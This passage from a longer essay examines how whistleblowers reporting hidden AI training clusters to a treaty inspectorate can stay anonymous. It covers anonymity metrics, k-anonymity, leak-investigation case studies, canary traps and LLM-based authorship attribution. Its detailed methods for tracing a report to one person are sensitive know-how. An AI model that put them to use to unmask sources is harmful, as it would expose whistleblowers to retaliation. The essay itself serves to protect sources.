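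Halpin (2025), in *Unifying Privacy and AI*, defended entropy against Syverson. Halpin argued that no measure captures everything, but that without a common one, designers can each pick whichever measure makes their own technology look successful. Halpin also thinks designers should not count on an attacker running out of resources, since computing keeps getting cheaper. Both writers have a stake in the dispute, because Halpin works for Nym, a company whose mix network competes with Tor.

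Syverson objected that entropy depends on quantities nobody can determine, such as how many people are using a network at a given moment. Halpin replied that an attacker may be able to count the users even if the designers cannot. That is a fair defense of entropy as a description of the attacker's knowledge, but it makes matters worse for a source, who needs the figure before she decides whether to report and cannot see the investigator's list. Grégoire and Hamel also warn that it is hard to know how much confidence to place in the probabilities that go into the formula.

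An inspectorate that advises sources could work with a ceiling instead of exact values. If it has good reason to think that nobody in a team would attract more than 25% of the suspicion, then min-entropy is at least 2 bits, and by Tóth and colleagues' theorem H is also at least 2 bits. A single ceiling is easier to defend than twelve separate estimates, but after a public quarrel it would also be little more than a guess.

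A more recent criticism is that entropy, as designers normally use it, gives an average for each round of mixing and misses what an attacker learns by combining rounds. Mavroudis and Elahi (2025) argue this in *LLMix*, where they trained a language model on simulated mix traffic and used it to identify which of several users kept writing to the same recipient. The model did better the more messages it observed. The averaging causes the problem, since the same formula can account for combined rounds if one updates the probabilities after every round and calculates H at the end.

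A source who reports more than once should do the same. Suppose each of three reports contains an independent clue that points to one engineer with a likelihood ratio of only 2. If she is on a team of twelve equally suspected people, any one clue would raise the probability that she is the source from 8% to 15%. If the investigator realizes that the same person wrote all three reports, the clues together raise it to 42%.

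*Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2018) reviews more than eighty privacy measures and finds no general agreement on the conditions a measure should meet. It recommends combining several that capture different aspects of privacy. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2011) offers a way to choose among them. It treats privacy as the attacker's error in estimating a secret, and shows that Shannon entropy and min-entropy are special cases. The right measure then depends on what the attacker is trying to do and how much his mistakes matter to him.

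If every wrong accusation is equally bad for the head of security, his best strategy is to name the most likely suspect. He will be wrong 92% of the time in the team whose members are equally suspected and 50% of the time in the team with one chief suspect. A company that has to defend a dismissal in court may find even a 50% chance of error too risky. A security service willing to detain all twelve loses little by being wrong about eleven, and it will detain the source however evenly suspicion is spread.

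## Leaving out details until several people could have written the report

A source can choose what to put in her report, though she cannot change whom the head of security already distrusts. If she leaves out a fact that only three people knew, perhaps six or twelve people could have written the report. Researchers who publish medical and census records have studied such omissions for decades and have defined precisely when a record fits enough people.

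### How k-anonymity works

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers medical records covering about 135,000 employees and their families. The agency removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code (postal code), birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the list of registered voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list gave the same three facts with each voter's name. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. A medical record with the same three values therefore seemed to be the governor's. Sweeney also estimated from census figures that ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population.

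Each of these facts is an identifying detail because it narrows down who the patient could be without naming anyone. A combination of these details that can single someone out is called a quasi-identifier. A published table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of identifying details in it appears in at least k records. Anyone who compares the table with a list of names then finds at least k records that fit a given person equally well.

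In *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression* (2002), Sweeney describes two ways to meet the condition. Generalization replaces a value with a vaguer one that is still true. For example, the ZIP codes 02138 and 02139 both become 0213*, then 021** after another step. Suppression removes the value altogether. Neither method adds false information, as random errors would, which matters because an inspectorate may send a team to the address it receives. Sweeney measures the loss of precision by the share of possible generalization steps applied to each value, so a ZIP code with three possible steps loses a third of its precision at the first one. This is a poor measure of a tip's usefulness, because an inspectorate needs the last digit of a street number but can do without the hour at which a training run crashed.

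A tip also differs from a table because it is a single record, with no others to blend in with. Sweeney's earlier condition, k-map, fits a tip better because it requires the record to match at least k people in the outside world. Sweeney noted that a data holder can rarely check this, since it depends on information other people hold. Sweeney therefore counted matches within the published table instead, which a source cannot do with a single tip.

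### Each fact as a filter

In a hypothetical case, the twelve-person team trains its model in a leased building. About 200 people know the building and its unusually large power supply, including guards, electricians and the landlord's staff. Forty of them know it holds AI chips, and twelve of those know a training run is under way. Six of the twelve know the model's size. Three of the twelve were on shift when the run crashed one night, but two of those three were technicians who never learned the size.

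Every fact in a report rules out the people who did not know it, so adding a fact can only shrink the anonymity set or leave it unchanged. The last column of the table below assumes that the investigator sees the whole report and suspects everyone in the set equally.

| What the report states | Anonymity set | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Address and power supply | 200 | 0.5% |
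| Address and AI chips | 40 | 2.5% |
| Address, chips and a training run | 12 | 8% |
| The same, plus the model's exact size | 6 | 17% |
| Address, chips, run and the hour of the crash | 3 | 33% |
| All of these facts | 1 | 100% |
| Address, chips, a run "above the legal limit" that "has crashed at least once" | 12 | 8% |

Reporting only the model's size leaves six suspects, and reporting only the crash leaves three, but reporting both identifies the source. If all twelve know that the run exceeds the limit and have heard that it crashed at some point, the vaguer report in the last row gives the inspectorate nearly as much information as the full one and leaves all twelve under suspicion.

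The figure of 200 is too high, however, because the anonymity set should count people who knew the facts and might have thought them worth reporting. Most of the 200 saw only a building that could draw a lot of electricity, and they had no reason to report it. Suppose that each of the 160 who did not know about the chips is one-twentieth as likely to report as each of the forty who did. Together the 160 then add only as much cover as eight people who knew, so a source who knew about the chips is as well hidden as in a group of 48 equally likely suspects.

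### What justifies an inspection and what makes a tip credible

An inspectorate needs the address of a hidden cluster above all, and this is often the most widely known fact about it. A source who sends only the address may therefore be hard to identify, but the same report might also come from a crank, a competitor or a guard with a grudge. The draft treaty requires credible information before a challenge inspection, and far fewer people know the facts that would persuade a skeptical council, such as the model's size.

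These two needs conflict less if the agreement limits where chips may be kept than if it limits only how they are used, because more people could report a violation. Under the draft treaty's monitoring rule, 1,000 chips in an undeclared building are a violation even if nobody has switched them on. In the example, forty people could report that. If the agreement limited only the size of training runs, a source would have to be one of the twelve to report anything definite, and perhaps one of the six to show that the run was too large.

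A detail makes a report more credible if few outsiders could know it, but it puts the source at risk if few insiders know it. Suppose the chips arrived in crates labeled as freezer compressors, and all forty people who know about the chips also know about the crates. An outsider would be unlikely to guess this, and the inspectorate could check it against customs records. If one in fifty tips that give only an address is correct, the odds that such a tip is true are 1:49. Adding a correct detail that an honest insider would include, but that only one fabricator in a hundred would guess, raises the odds to 100:49, or a probability of 67%, while leaving forty possible sources.

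The faulty switches in the warehouse engineer's report were worse for both anonymity and credibility. Only three people had heard about them. The inspectorate could not check them before it arrived, and anyone who knew a little about data centers could have invented them. Details that nobody can verify add little credibility, though sources may be tempted to include them because they sound authentic.

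Sending little more than an address works best for reporting a hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips or more. It does not help an insider who wants to report a secret run on a cluster that inspectors already monitor. The inspectors know where the chips are, so the insider has to tell them what the chips are doing, and by the earlier estimate only 5 to 50 people could do that. This approach also fails for banned research on eight chips, because the only people who know the address may be the one to five researchers.

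### Where k-anonymity fails

Even a report that ten people could have written may harm its author. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues imagine a woman who sees an ambulance take her neighbor to the hospital and then looks for him in the hospital's published records. The four patients who match his age and ZIP code all have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without finding out which record is his. The researchers estimate that dividing 60,000 records into groups of five would expose about 740 people in this way if a condition with three possible values were spread among the records at random. Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive fact.

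An investigator may not need to know who wrote a tip to retaliate. If a report gives the model's size and the six people who know it all belong to one evaluation team, he learns which team the report came from and can lock the whole team out of the project. It would be harder to lock out six people from four teams whose work the project still needs. A source choosing between two facts that equally many people know should usually prefer the one spread across more teams.

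#### Outside knowledge

An investigator can combine a report with other information. In another example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, a patient's age and ZIP code match four records, two for heart disease and two for a viral infection. Someone who knows that the patient is Japanese and that heart disease is very rare in Japan would conclude that the patient has the infection. Wagner and Eckhoff point out that k-anonymity resembles the size of the anonymity set but does not account for the adversary. A report whose details fit twelve people therefore leaves only three suspects if the other nine have alibis.

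People in published records are harder to identify because most attackers know little about them. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that Sweeney's famous match was less certain than people assume. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code might have shared the governor's date of birth. Barth-Jones estimated a 62 to 66% chance that the voter list alone had led to the right man. The identification was secure because newspapers and television had covered Weld's collapse and hospital stay.

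Barth-Jones calls the belief that attackers have a complete list of candidates "the myth of the perfect population register". In a 2011 test for the US government, a team with commercial data correctly matched only two of about 15,000 patient records that met federal privacy rules. But Barth-Jones allows that someone with personal knowledge of a small or isolated population could have an almost complete list of it for a limited time. A head of security who knows everyone with clearance for a project comes close to having such a list. Privacy rules usually cover different cases. Cohen (2022) notes in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that the US law on student records protects only against people who lack "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances", and a source's employer has a great deal of such knowledge.

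#### Clues from the omission itself

The way someone removes details can also reveal those details. Cohen studied methods that generalize data only as much as a privacy rule requires, and proved that a reader can sometimes recover much of what they hide. If the method generalized a value, the reader knows that the original value would have broken the rule. The proofs use specially constructed data, so they do not show how often this would work in practice. But the same reasoning applies to an inspectorate that edits tips.

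Suppose the inspectorate publicly promises to remove details only until at least ten people could have written a report. The investigator obtains an edited report that mentions the training run, with a visible gap after it. He knows the missing detail must have cut the number of possible writers from twelve to fewer than ten. He can guess that it was the model's size or the crash, and rule out the four team members who knew about neither. A standard form with no room for sizes or times would avoid this, because every report would leave out the same kinds of detail.

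#### Successive reports

Even if each of two reports could have come from many people, combining them can leave only one possible person. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of a patient who visits two hospitals. Her employer finds four records that fit her in one hospital's data and six in the other's, but only one disease appears in both sets of records, so the employer learns her diagnosis. They tested the attack on two census databases. From each database, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other.

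Experts made this mistake when preparing the records of 476,532 students in Harvard and MIT online courses for release. They applied k-anonymity with k = 5 to several sets of details separately, but Cohen found that 7.1% of the students were unique when all those details were combined. Cohen then searched for 135 of the most exposed students on LinkedIn and identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%.

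A source in a team of twelve faces worse odds. If each of her reports fits her and four colleagues picked at random each time, there is an 11% chance that she is the only person who fits both of the first two reports. After three reports, the chance is 54%. This assumes that the investigator correctly attributes all the reports to one person, which he probably would in such a small team.

Sweeney recommends basing each later release on the earlier one, so that it contains nothing more specific. A source can follow a less strict version of this advice by using only facts that everybody in her first anonymity set also knew. This is difficult when the inspectorate follows up, because it usually asks for exactly what the first report left out.

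#### What the source cannot see

All these precautions require the source to know who else knows each fact, and in a compartmentalized project she often does not. She may believe that the whole team knows the model's size because the two people at the next desks do. If she asks around to check, her colleagues may later remember her questions.

She can guess more safely how many people know a fact by considering how she learned it. If a manager announced it to the full team, or if it is visible from a corridor everyone uses, she has seen for herself that others know it. If she learned it in a private conversation or from a file, she should assume that very few people do. More people may know than she thinks, but if a fourth person heard about the crash, that protects her only if the investigator knows or suspects it.

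### Minimum group sizes in practice

Institutions that publish data about people often set a minimum size for any group they describe. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains the rule for data from Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs. Researchers may not publish a count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could calculate one. In the policy's example, a table covers 2,690 patients and omits only the number aged 85 or over. The other age groups add up to 2,684, so the missing number must be 6, and the researcher must also hide the count for a second group.

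Other minimums vary. In its *Small Numbers Standards* (2025), the Arkansas Department of Health tells staff to hide most counts from 1 to 9. For its studies of cancer care, the National Cancer Institute (2022) hides counts from 1 to 4 in national figures, but from 1 to 10 in figures from a single regional registry, where a reader has fewer people to consider. According to Cohen, the US Department of Education calls three the absolute minimum and mentions five or ten as safer choices. None of these minimums makes identification impossible. The Illinois Department of Public Health (2025) concedes that without clear, evidence-based rules, such decisions often come down to custom and personal intuition.

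Employee surveys are a closer parallel, because the reader who might retaliate is the employer. Until recently, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, ran a central survey of federal staff. According to NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), OPM gave each agency results by work unit, in units of ten, and never for individuals. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) now tells agencies how to run their own surveys. They must ask whether employees can disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. They should also tell employees who will see the data, including that individual responses go to OPM and the White House budget office. The Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* warns that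 agencies using ordinary consumer survey tools risk their employees' privacy and trust. A minimum group size limits what readers of the results can see, but not what the people who hold the individual answers can see.

These rules would greatly restrict what an inspectorate could pass on from tips about small projects. In the warehouse, eight people knew about the training run. With a minimum of five, the inspectorate could pass on that fact but not the one about the switches, and the Medicare rule would forbid both. Health researchers can hide one number and still have the rest of the table, but if an inspectorate hid every fact known to ten people or fewer, it might have only an address left to pass on.

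NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects detailed reports without making all the details public. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used it to report errors and hazards. Reporters give their names and contact details so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, and removes the names of people and companies before adding the report to a public database. The database gives the month of an incident instead of the day, and a six-hour block instead of the exact time.

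An inspectorate could likewise use a source's full account to judge whether she is credible, and then give its inspectors only the address. She would then face much less of a trade-off between being believed and staying anonymous, as long as nobody passed the account on. The draft treaty's requirement to share everything with the United States and China would defeat this arrangement. NASA's task is also easier. When a report's date is vague, a great many pilots could have filed it, but a team of twelve still has only twelve possible sources. Few people have a motive to hunt for NASA's reporters, because most of them describe mishaps, often their own.

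### Differential privacy in a group of five

Differential privacy avoids several weaknesses of k-anonymity by adding randomness. Under the definition that Ganta and colleagues use, a randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set of outputs S and any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data. One person's answer can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and it weakens only gradually over repeated releases.

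Suppose five people work on a hidden project, and each regularly tells an automated system whether they have seen a violation. The system does not pass on their answers. It only raises or does not raise an alarm, with enough randomness to satisfy the definition at ε = 1. If it may raise a false alarm no more than 1% of the time, the definition sets these upper limits:

| People who report a violation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
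|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of an alarm | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 20% | 55% | 83% |

A lone source's report would almost never set off the alarm, and even if it did, the inspectorate would learn little. Her report can make the alarm at most 2.7 times as likely, which protects her from the investigator but also limits what the inspectorate can learn from her. If the inspectorate had thought that one site in a hundred hid a violation, the alarm would raise that estimate to no more than 2.7%.

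The limit for a single report is the same in a large group, but many more people can report. If 200 of 1,000 employees report a violation, a standard method with ε = 1 changes the published count by about one person on average, which hardly matters. If only one of five people reports, the typical error is as large as the true count the inspectorate wants to know.

Weaker privacy would make the alarm more useful. For one report to trigger it half the time, with false alarms still at 1%, e^ε would have to be at least 50. An investigator who saw the alarm would then have good reason to think one of the five had talked. The inspectorate could instead keep ε = 1 and accept false alarms 20% of the time. One report could then raise the chance of an alarm to 54%, but the inspectorate would have to inspect one in five sites where nobody had reported anything, and an alarm would still be weak evidence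 of a violation.

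## How investigators trace a report to one person

Investigators usually begin by listing everyone who had the information in the report. They compare the list with records such as phone calls, emails and door badges, and set aside the people who don't fit. Then they question or watch whoever remains. Prosecutions for leaks to the American press show this method in unusual detail, because an FBI agent who wants a warrant has to give a judge the evidence in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and some affidavits later become public.

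The accused in those cases gave secrets to journalists, not to an inspectorate, so applying the cases to an AI agreement is an inference. The FBI also has powers that a company lacks, such as tapping private phones, though a state that hid a project would probably have them too.

### From an access list to one name

In May 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to an online news outlet. The outlet gave a copy to the agency that had written the report. According to *Criminal Complaint* (2017), by the FBI agent Justin Garrick, the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency therefore checked who had printed the report and found six people. It then examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet.

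The FBI learned of the leak on 1 June. Two days later Garrick spoke to Winner at her home, and she admitted to the leak. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*, she received five years and three months in prison. Garrick does not say what the emails were about. The agency would have had two suspects if one of the other five had also written to the outlet, even about a subscription, and still six if Winner had never emailed it from work.

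The list was longer in the case of Henry Frese, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2018 a journalist published eight articles that drew on five classified reports. According to FBI agent Donny Kim's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Search and Seizure Warrant* (2019), computer logs showed that only 26 people had opened all five. More people may well have opened any one of them, so each additional report the journalist used could shorten the FBI's list.

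The FBI then looked for connections between Frese and the journalist. The two followed each other on Twitter, and public records listed them at the same home address for a year. The day after one of their phone calls, Frese searched a classified system for a subject that had nothing to do with his job, and 29 minutes later he opened one of the five reports. On at least eight days when an article appeared, his phone had been in contact with its author, a colleague of hers, or both. In August 2019 a judge allowed the FBI to tap his phone, and in September agents heard him describe another secret report to the colleague. The logs alone would have left 26 suspects. Much of what singled him out was ordinary information about his private life, of the kind that people in a small team often know about each other.

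#### A long list that gave no protection

The case of Stephen Jin-Woo Kim, an intelligence adviser at the State Department, concerned a report on North Korea that went out to the intelligence agencies one morning in June 2009. A Fox News reporter published its contents the same day. The FBI agent Reginald Reyes told the court in *Application for a Search Warrant* (2010) that more than 95 people besides Kim had opened the report before the article appeared. By the measures described earlier, each member of a group that size is quite well hidden if the investigator suspects them all equally.

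But the FBI found only one person, Stephen Kim, who had both opened the report and been in contact with the reporter that day. The reporter worked from a booth in the State Department's own building. At 10:15 someone called Kim's desk from the reporter's desk phone, and two minutes later someone called back from Kim's phone and stayed on the line for more than eleven minutes. Someone using Kim's account then opened the report three times between 11:27 and 11:48, while badge records placed Kim in his office suite. Four other people admitted to some contact with the reporter or the news organization, but between six weeks and nine years earlier. They denied being the source, and Reyes had found nothing to discredit them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former State Department official pleads guilty in leak to Fox News* (2014), Kim later accepted a sentence of 13 months.

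In a commentary on the affidavit, the Federation of American Scientists noted how closely the government could monitor its classified networks and match what people opened with their outside communications. The table below shows how far that matching had to narrow the list of possible sources. Its third column gives the information, in bits, needed to single out one person if everyone on the list is equally likely to be the source.

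| Case | People on the access list | Bits needed | Records that singled out the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 6 | 2.6 | Email on work computers |
| Frese | 26 | 4.7 | Calls, searches, home address, Twitter |
| Stephen Kim | More than 96 | At least 6.6 | Desk phone calls on the day |

Identifying one of the eight people who knew about the warehouse takes only 3 bits of information, so a much weaker clue will do. Suppose an innocent person has a one-in-ten chance of fitting a clue, such as having taken the afternoon off before the tip arrived. In Stephen Kim's case, about nine or ten of the 95 other people would have fitted it. There is a 48% chance that none of the engineer's seven colleagues would fit it, which would leave her as the only suspect.

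Court cases make this method look more reliable than it is, because there is no case when an access list doesn't lead agents to a suspect. The cases also disproportionately involve people who were careless about how they contacted reporters. Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer, Stephen Kim used a government desk phone, and Frese made ordinary calls. An engineer who sends one encrypted message from home leaves no such record for her employer to find.

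### When the contact is encrypted

A more recent case suggests that hiding contact with a reporter may not be enough. In January 2026 the FBI arrested Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a government contractor, and prosecutors charged him with unlawfully keeping classified information. He had written to a Washington Post reporter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, using messages that were deleted automatically after a day. The account that follows is the government's allegation, taken from FBI agent Matthew Johnson's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026).

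On 28 October 2025 Perez-Lugones took a screenshot of a top-secret report, pasted it into an unmarked Word document and printed it. The report ended with four bullet points, but his cropping made one illegible. Three days later the Post quoted only the other three. Four more articles appeared by early January, each containing information from a report he had opened or printed one to six days earlier.

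In January he switched to copying by hand onto a yellow notepad. Handwriting leaves no printing record, but Johnson could describe him looking back and forth between the screen and the pad, leaving with a page, and driving home. The FBI read his Signal messages only after agents stopped him outside his home on 8 January and he agreed to unlock his phone. The messages from the last day had not yet been automatically deleted, and they included classified files. By then the FBI had the printouts, the dates and the missing bullet point, and it had not needed to break Signal's encryption to get them.

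According to the FBI, Perez-Lugones, Winner and Frese all looked up material that their jobs did not require, so their names stood out in the access records. But the warehouse engineer knows the address because she works there with seven other people, and a log of who entered the building or opened the project's files would not distinguish her from them.

She would lose that advantage if she went looking for more evidence. After Perez-Lugones sent the reporter one document, the reporter asked him for more detail if he could get it safely. An inspectorate would be tempted to do the same, for instance by asking the engineer for the exact size of the model. If she had to open a file for the first time to answer, the access record would show that she did so between her first and second reports. The inspectorate would do better to ask her only about what she already knows and to tell her not to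 look anything up.

### Two hunts that failed

Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who worked on fighter radar at a closed research institute in Moscow, photographed secret documents for the CIA. To answer the agency's questions, he had to borrow papers outside his own work, and the institute's library recorded each loan on a card. According to the CIA's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, he warned in 1980 that if the KGB, the Soviet security service, ever suspected a leak, the card would quickly lead investigators to him. The CIA forged a clean copy, and in March 1981 he swapped it for the real one.

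In April 1983 security staff at Tolkachev's institute urgently demanded a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter aircraft's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had given the CIA information about it the month before. He took the next day off, drove to a country house and burned everything that would burn, then threw the charred metal parts out of the car on the way back to Moscow. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him.

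He went on working for the CIA for about two more years, so the list alone evidently did not identify him. The CIA's account omits how many people were on it and what records the investigators compared it with. The demand for a list could still have exposed him, because an investigator who lets staff know that he is compiling one can watch how they react, which made both a sudden day off and the fire risky.

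The institute also made reporting harder without knowing whom to suspect. By December 1982 nearly all staff had to hand in their passes whenever they left the building and needed written permission to leave during working hours, except for lunch. Tolkachev could no longer safely take documents home, and his output fell. A company that suspected a leak from a hidden project could likewise ban phones, split up teams and restrict files before identifying anyone.

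The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985. According to the CIA's *Adolf Tolkachev* (2008), suspicion fell first on Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had been due to handle him in Moscow, and later information showed that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had also betrayed him. An earlier search of Tolkachev's workplace had not exposed him, but people at the CIA could, because the agency had to know who he was to meet and pay him. An anonymous channel avoids that risk.

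#### Barclays and the letter writer

A private company tried to identify an anonymous writer in 2016, after a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to be a shareholder and criticized the hiring of a senior employee and chief executive Jes Staley's role in earlier events involving that person. A second letter, supposedly from Barclays employees, arrived three days later and raised similar concerns. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, gives a day-by-day account of what Staley did.

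Staley believed the first writer was a former colleague from another firm who was acting out of malice. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to identify the writer. The next day senior colleagues advised him not to pursue this, and he stopped. In July he misunderstood an update from the compliance department, which handles whistleblowing cases, and thought the department no longer treated the letter as a whistleblower's. He told the security department to resume.

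The department sent the envelope to an employee in the United States, who consulted outside contacts. Within fifteen days of Staley's office supplying a copy of the envelope, those contacts had found the date, time, place and price of the postage. The department then tried to get video of the purchase but failed, and on 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the writer.

The bank's best clue came from the post office, even though paper mail avoids computer networks. But the bank had no fixed list of suspects, because people at two or more companies might have known the facts in the letter. In a team of eight, the same postage record could have been enough to identify the sender without any video. An investigator would only have to check which of the eight had been in that town at that hour, which might be possible from travel bookings or phone records.

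British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in total, AP reported, and the Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to report every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The regulators learned about the hunt because the bank's board discovered it and notified them in early 2017. A government hiding an AI project has no regulator above it, so a source there could not rely on a similar penalty to deter the investigator.

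### Copies that differ

The cropped bullet point in the Perez-Lugones case accidentally made one copy of a document different from the rest. A similar accident helped identify Terry Albury, an FBI agent who leaked to the news site The Intercept. According to a Star Tribune report quoted in TheBlaze's *Sessions catches another alleged intelligence leaker* (2018), one leaked document had a gray highlight across a line of text, and the original had no such highlight. Albury had cut and pasted from that document and printed the result. In both cases, investigators had something to compare because a journalist reproduced or closely followed the copy.

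An investigator can also create such differences on purpose by giving each person a slightly different version of the same document and recording who received which. The difference might be a synonym, a comma, the spacing between words, or a figure. If a passage later turns up outside, he looks for the version that matches. This takes very little effort in a small team. Two possible wordings in each of three places give eight distinct versions, enough for everyone who knew about the warehouse. A fourth place gives sixteen, enough for a team of twelve.

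A source can avoid being traced through differences in wording or punctuation between copies of a memo if she describes what she has seen in her own words and doesn't send or quote documents. Tracing is harder to avoid when different groups are told different facts. A manager might tell one group that the next training run will start on 4 May, another 6 May, and a third 9 May. If inspectors then ask about 6 May, he knows which group talked, however the source phrased it.

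Being less precise helps here too, as with k-anonymity. If eight people have each been told a different chip count between 1,000 and 1,007, a report of "about 1,000 chips" fits all of them. The investigator could use larger differences, but staff need correct figures to do their work and may notice the discrepancy if they compare notes. The source is safest reporting facts she has observed herself, such as which building she enters every morning, because her employer cannot easily vary those facts from person to person.

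A planted fact can also damage the inspectorate. Suppose the head of security tells only one suspect that the company is moving its chips to a second warehouse. If inspectors go there and find it empty, he has identified the source, and the inspectorate has wasted a challenge inspection and probably lost some of its council's trust. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by checking power use, deliveries or satellite images for supporting evidence before acting on a surprising new claim, especially one that arrives soon after an earlier inspection.

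### Matching a report to staff messages

Finding out who knew each fact in a leak used to be slow manual work. In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a language model to do it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security team gives a news article about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

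It is not known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes in *Anonymous Sources* that the account came from one anonymous person. Other companies could build a similar system, though, since it requires only a capable model and permission to read the staff's messages.

Such a tool builds the access list automatically, using the facts in a report rather than the writer's style. In a company with thousands of employees, it might save a security team weeks of reading. The head of security at the warehouse would gain less because he already has a list of eight. But he could still ask the tool who had received a message about faulty switches and get the three names within minutes. He could do the same with every question the inspectors asked.

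The tool would miss anything people said aloud, such as a lunchtime complaint about the switches, so its list could look complete but leave out the real source. If a project kept no written messages, the tool would have little to analyze, but the team would also struggle to run a cluster.

Anonymous disclosures about AI companies have continued despite fear of such tools. AIWI selected 30 of the disclosures it tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about safety. The number of insiders behind each story ranged from one to more than 30. Many of the stories concerned matters that much of a company could see, such as shorter safety testing at OpenAI or workers' exposure to abusive requests at xAI, so they are weak evidence that one of eight people could stay unidentified.

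### Recognizing a writer's style

If the facts in a report fit several people equally well, an investigator may examine its writing style. Authorship attribution means deciding who wrote a text by comparing its vocabulary, punctuation, sentence structure and other habits with those of possible authors. It has long been used in disputes over books and ransom notes, and language models have made it less work.

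An anonymous report is easier to trace when there are few suspects. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) explain that the difficulty of matching an anonymous person to a known one depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the right person is among them. A random guess between two candidates is right half the time, but identifying one person among 10,000 requires very strong evidence. An investigator searching the open internet must also allow for the possibility that the author isn't among the candidates. The head of security at a hidden project has few candidates and good reason to think that the author is one of them.

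Comparing writing styles could be quite good at picking out the author within one team, even if it would be useless for searching a whole company. In a simple model, each innocent colleague independently has a 5% chance of writing more like the report than its real author does. The author is then the best match 90% of the time among three suspects, 70% among eight, and less than 1% among a hundred.

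Results from recent tests vary widely, largely because the tests gave the models different things to compare. The table below includes the accuracy of random guessing, since 40% accuracy is poor with three candidates but very good with a hundred.

| Texts | Candidates | Writing samples per candidate | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 3 | None | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Blog posts | 15 | None | 8.0% | 6.7% |
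| Blog posts and film reviews | 10 | 1 | About 85% | 10% |
| Computer code | Hundreds | 1 | About two-thirds | Below 1% |

The first two rows come from *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three small open models a blog post and a list of author labels, but no examples of anyone's writing. The figures are for the best of the three, Google's Gemma. It did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because the labels contained no information about style. Samples of each author's writing, or descriptions of their style, improved the results, but Habib and colleagues still judged current open models too weak for robust attribution.

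The other two rows come from the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Hu and colleagues got the 85% with a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and one known text from each author. In the test on code, the researchers ran a kind of tournament in which the model compared one small group of programmers at a time. The code result matters for AI engineers, whose employer has a large archive of their code, but it would help an investigator only if a source sent code with her report.

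The choice of model makes a large difference. Habib and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who gave three models samples of each author's writing. GPT-4 scored 84%, GPT-3.5 scored 31%, and the open model Mistral scored 11%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, so an investigator with a current model would probably do at least as well as they did. An investigator who was right 85% of the time would still accuse an innocent person in about one case in seven.

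An employer also has far more than one sample of an employee's writing. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the other seven. They also used the method to confirm who wrote a disputed book in the *Oz* series. Some engineers have written several years of messages at work, which may amount to as many words as an author's books.

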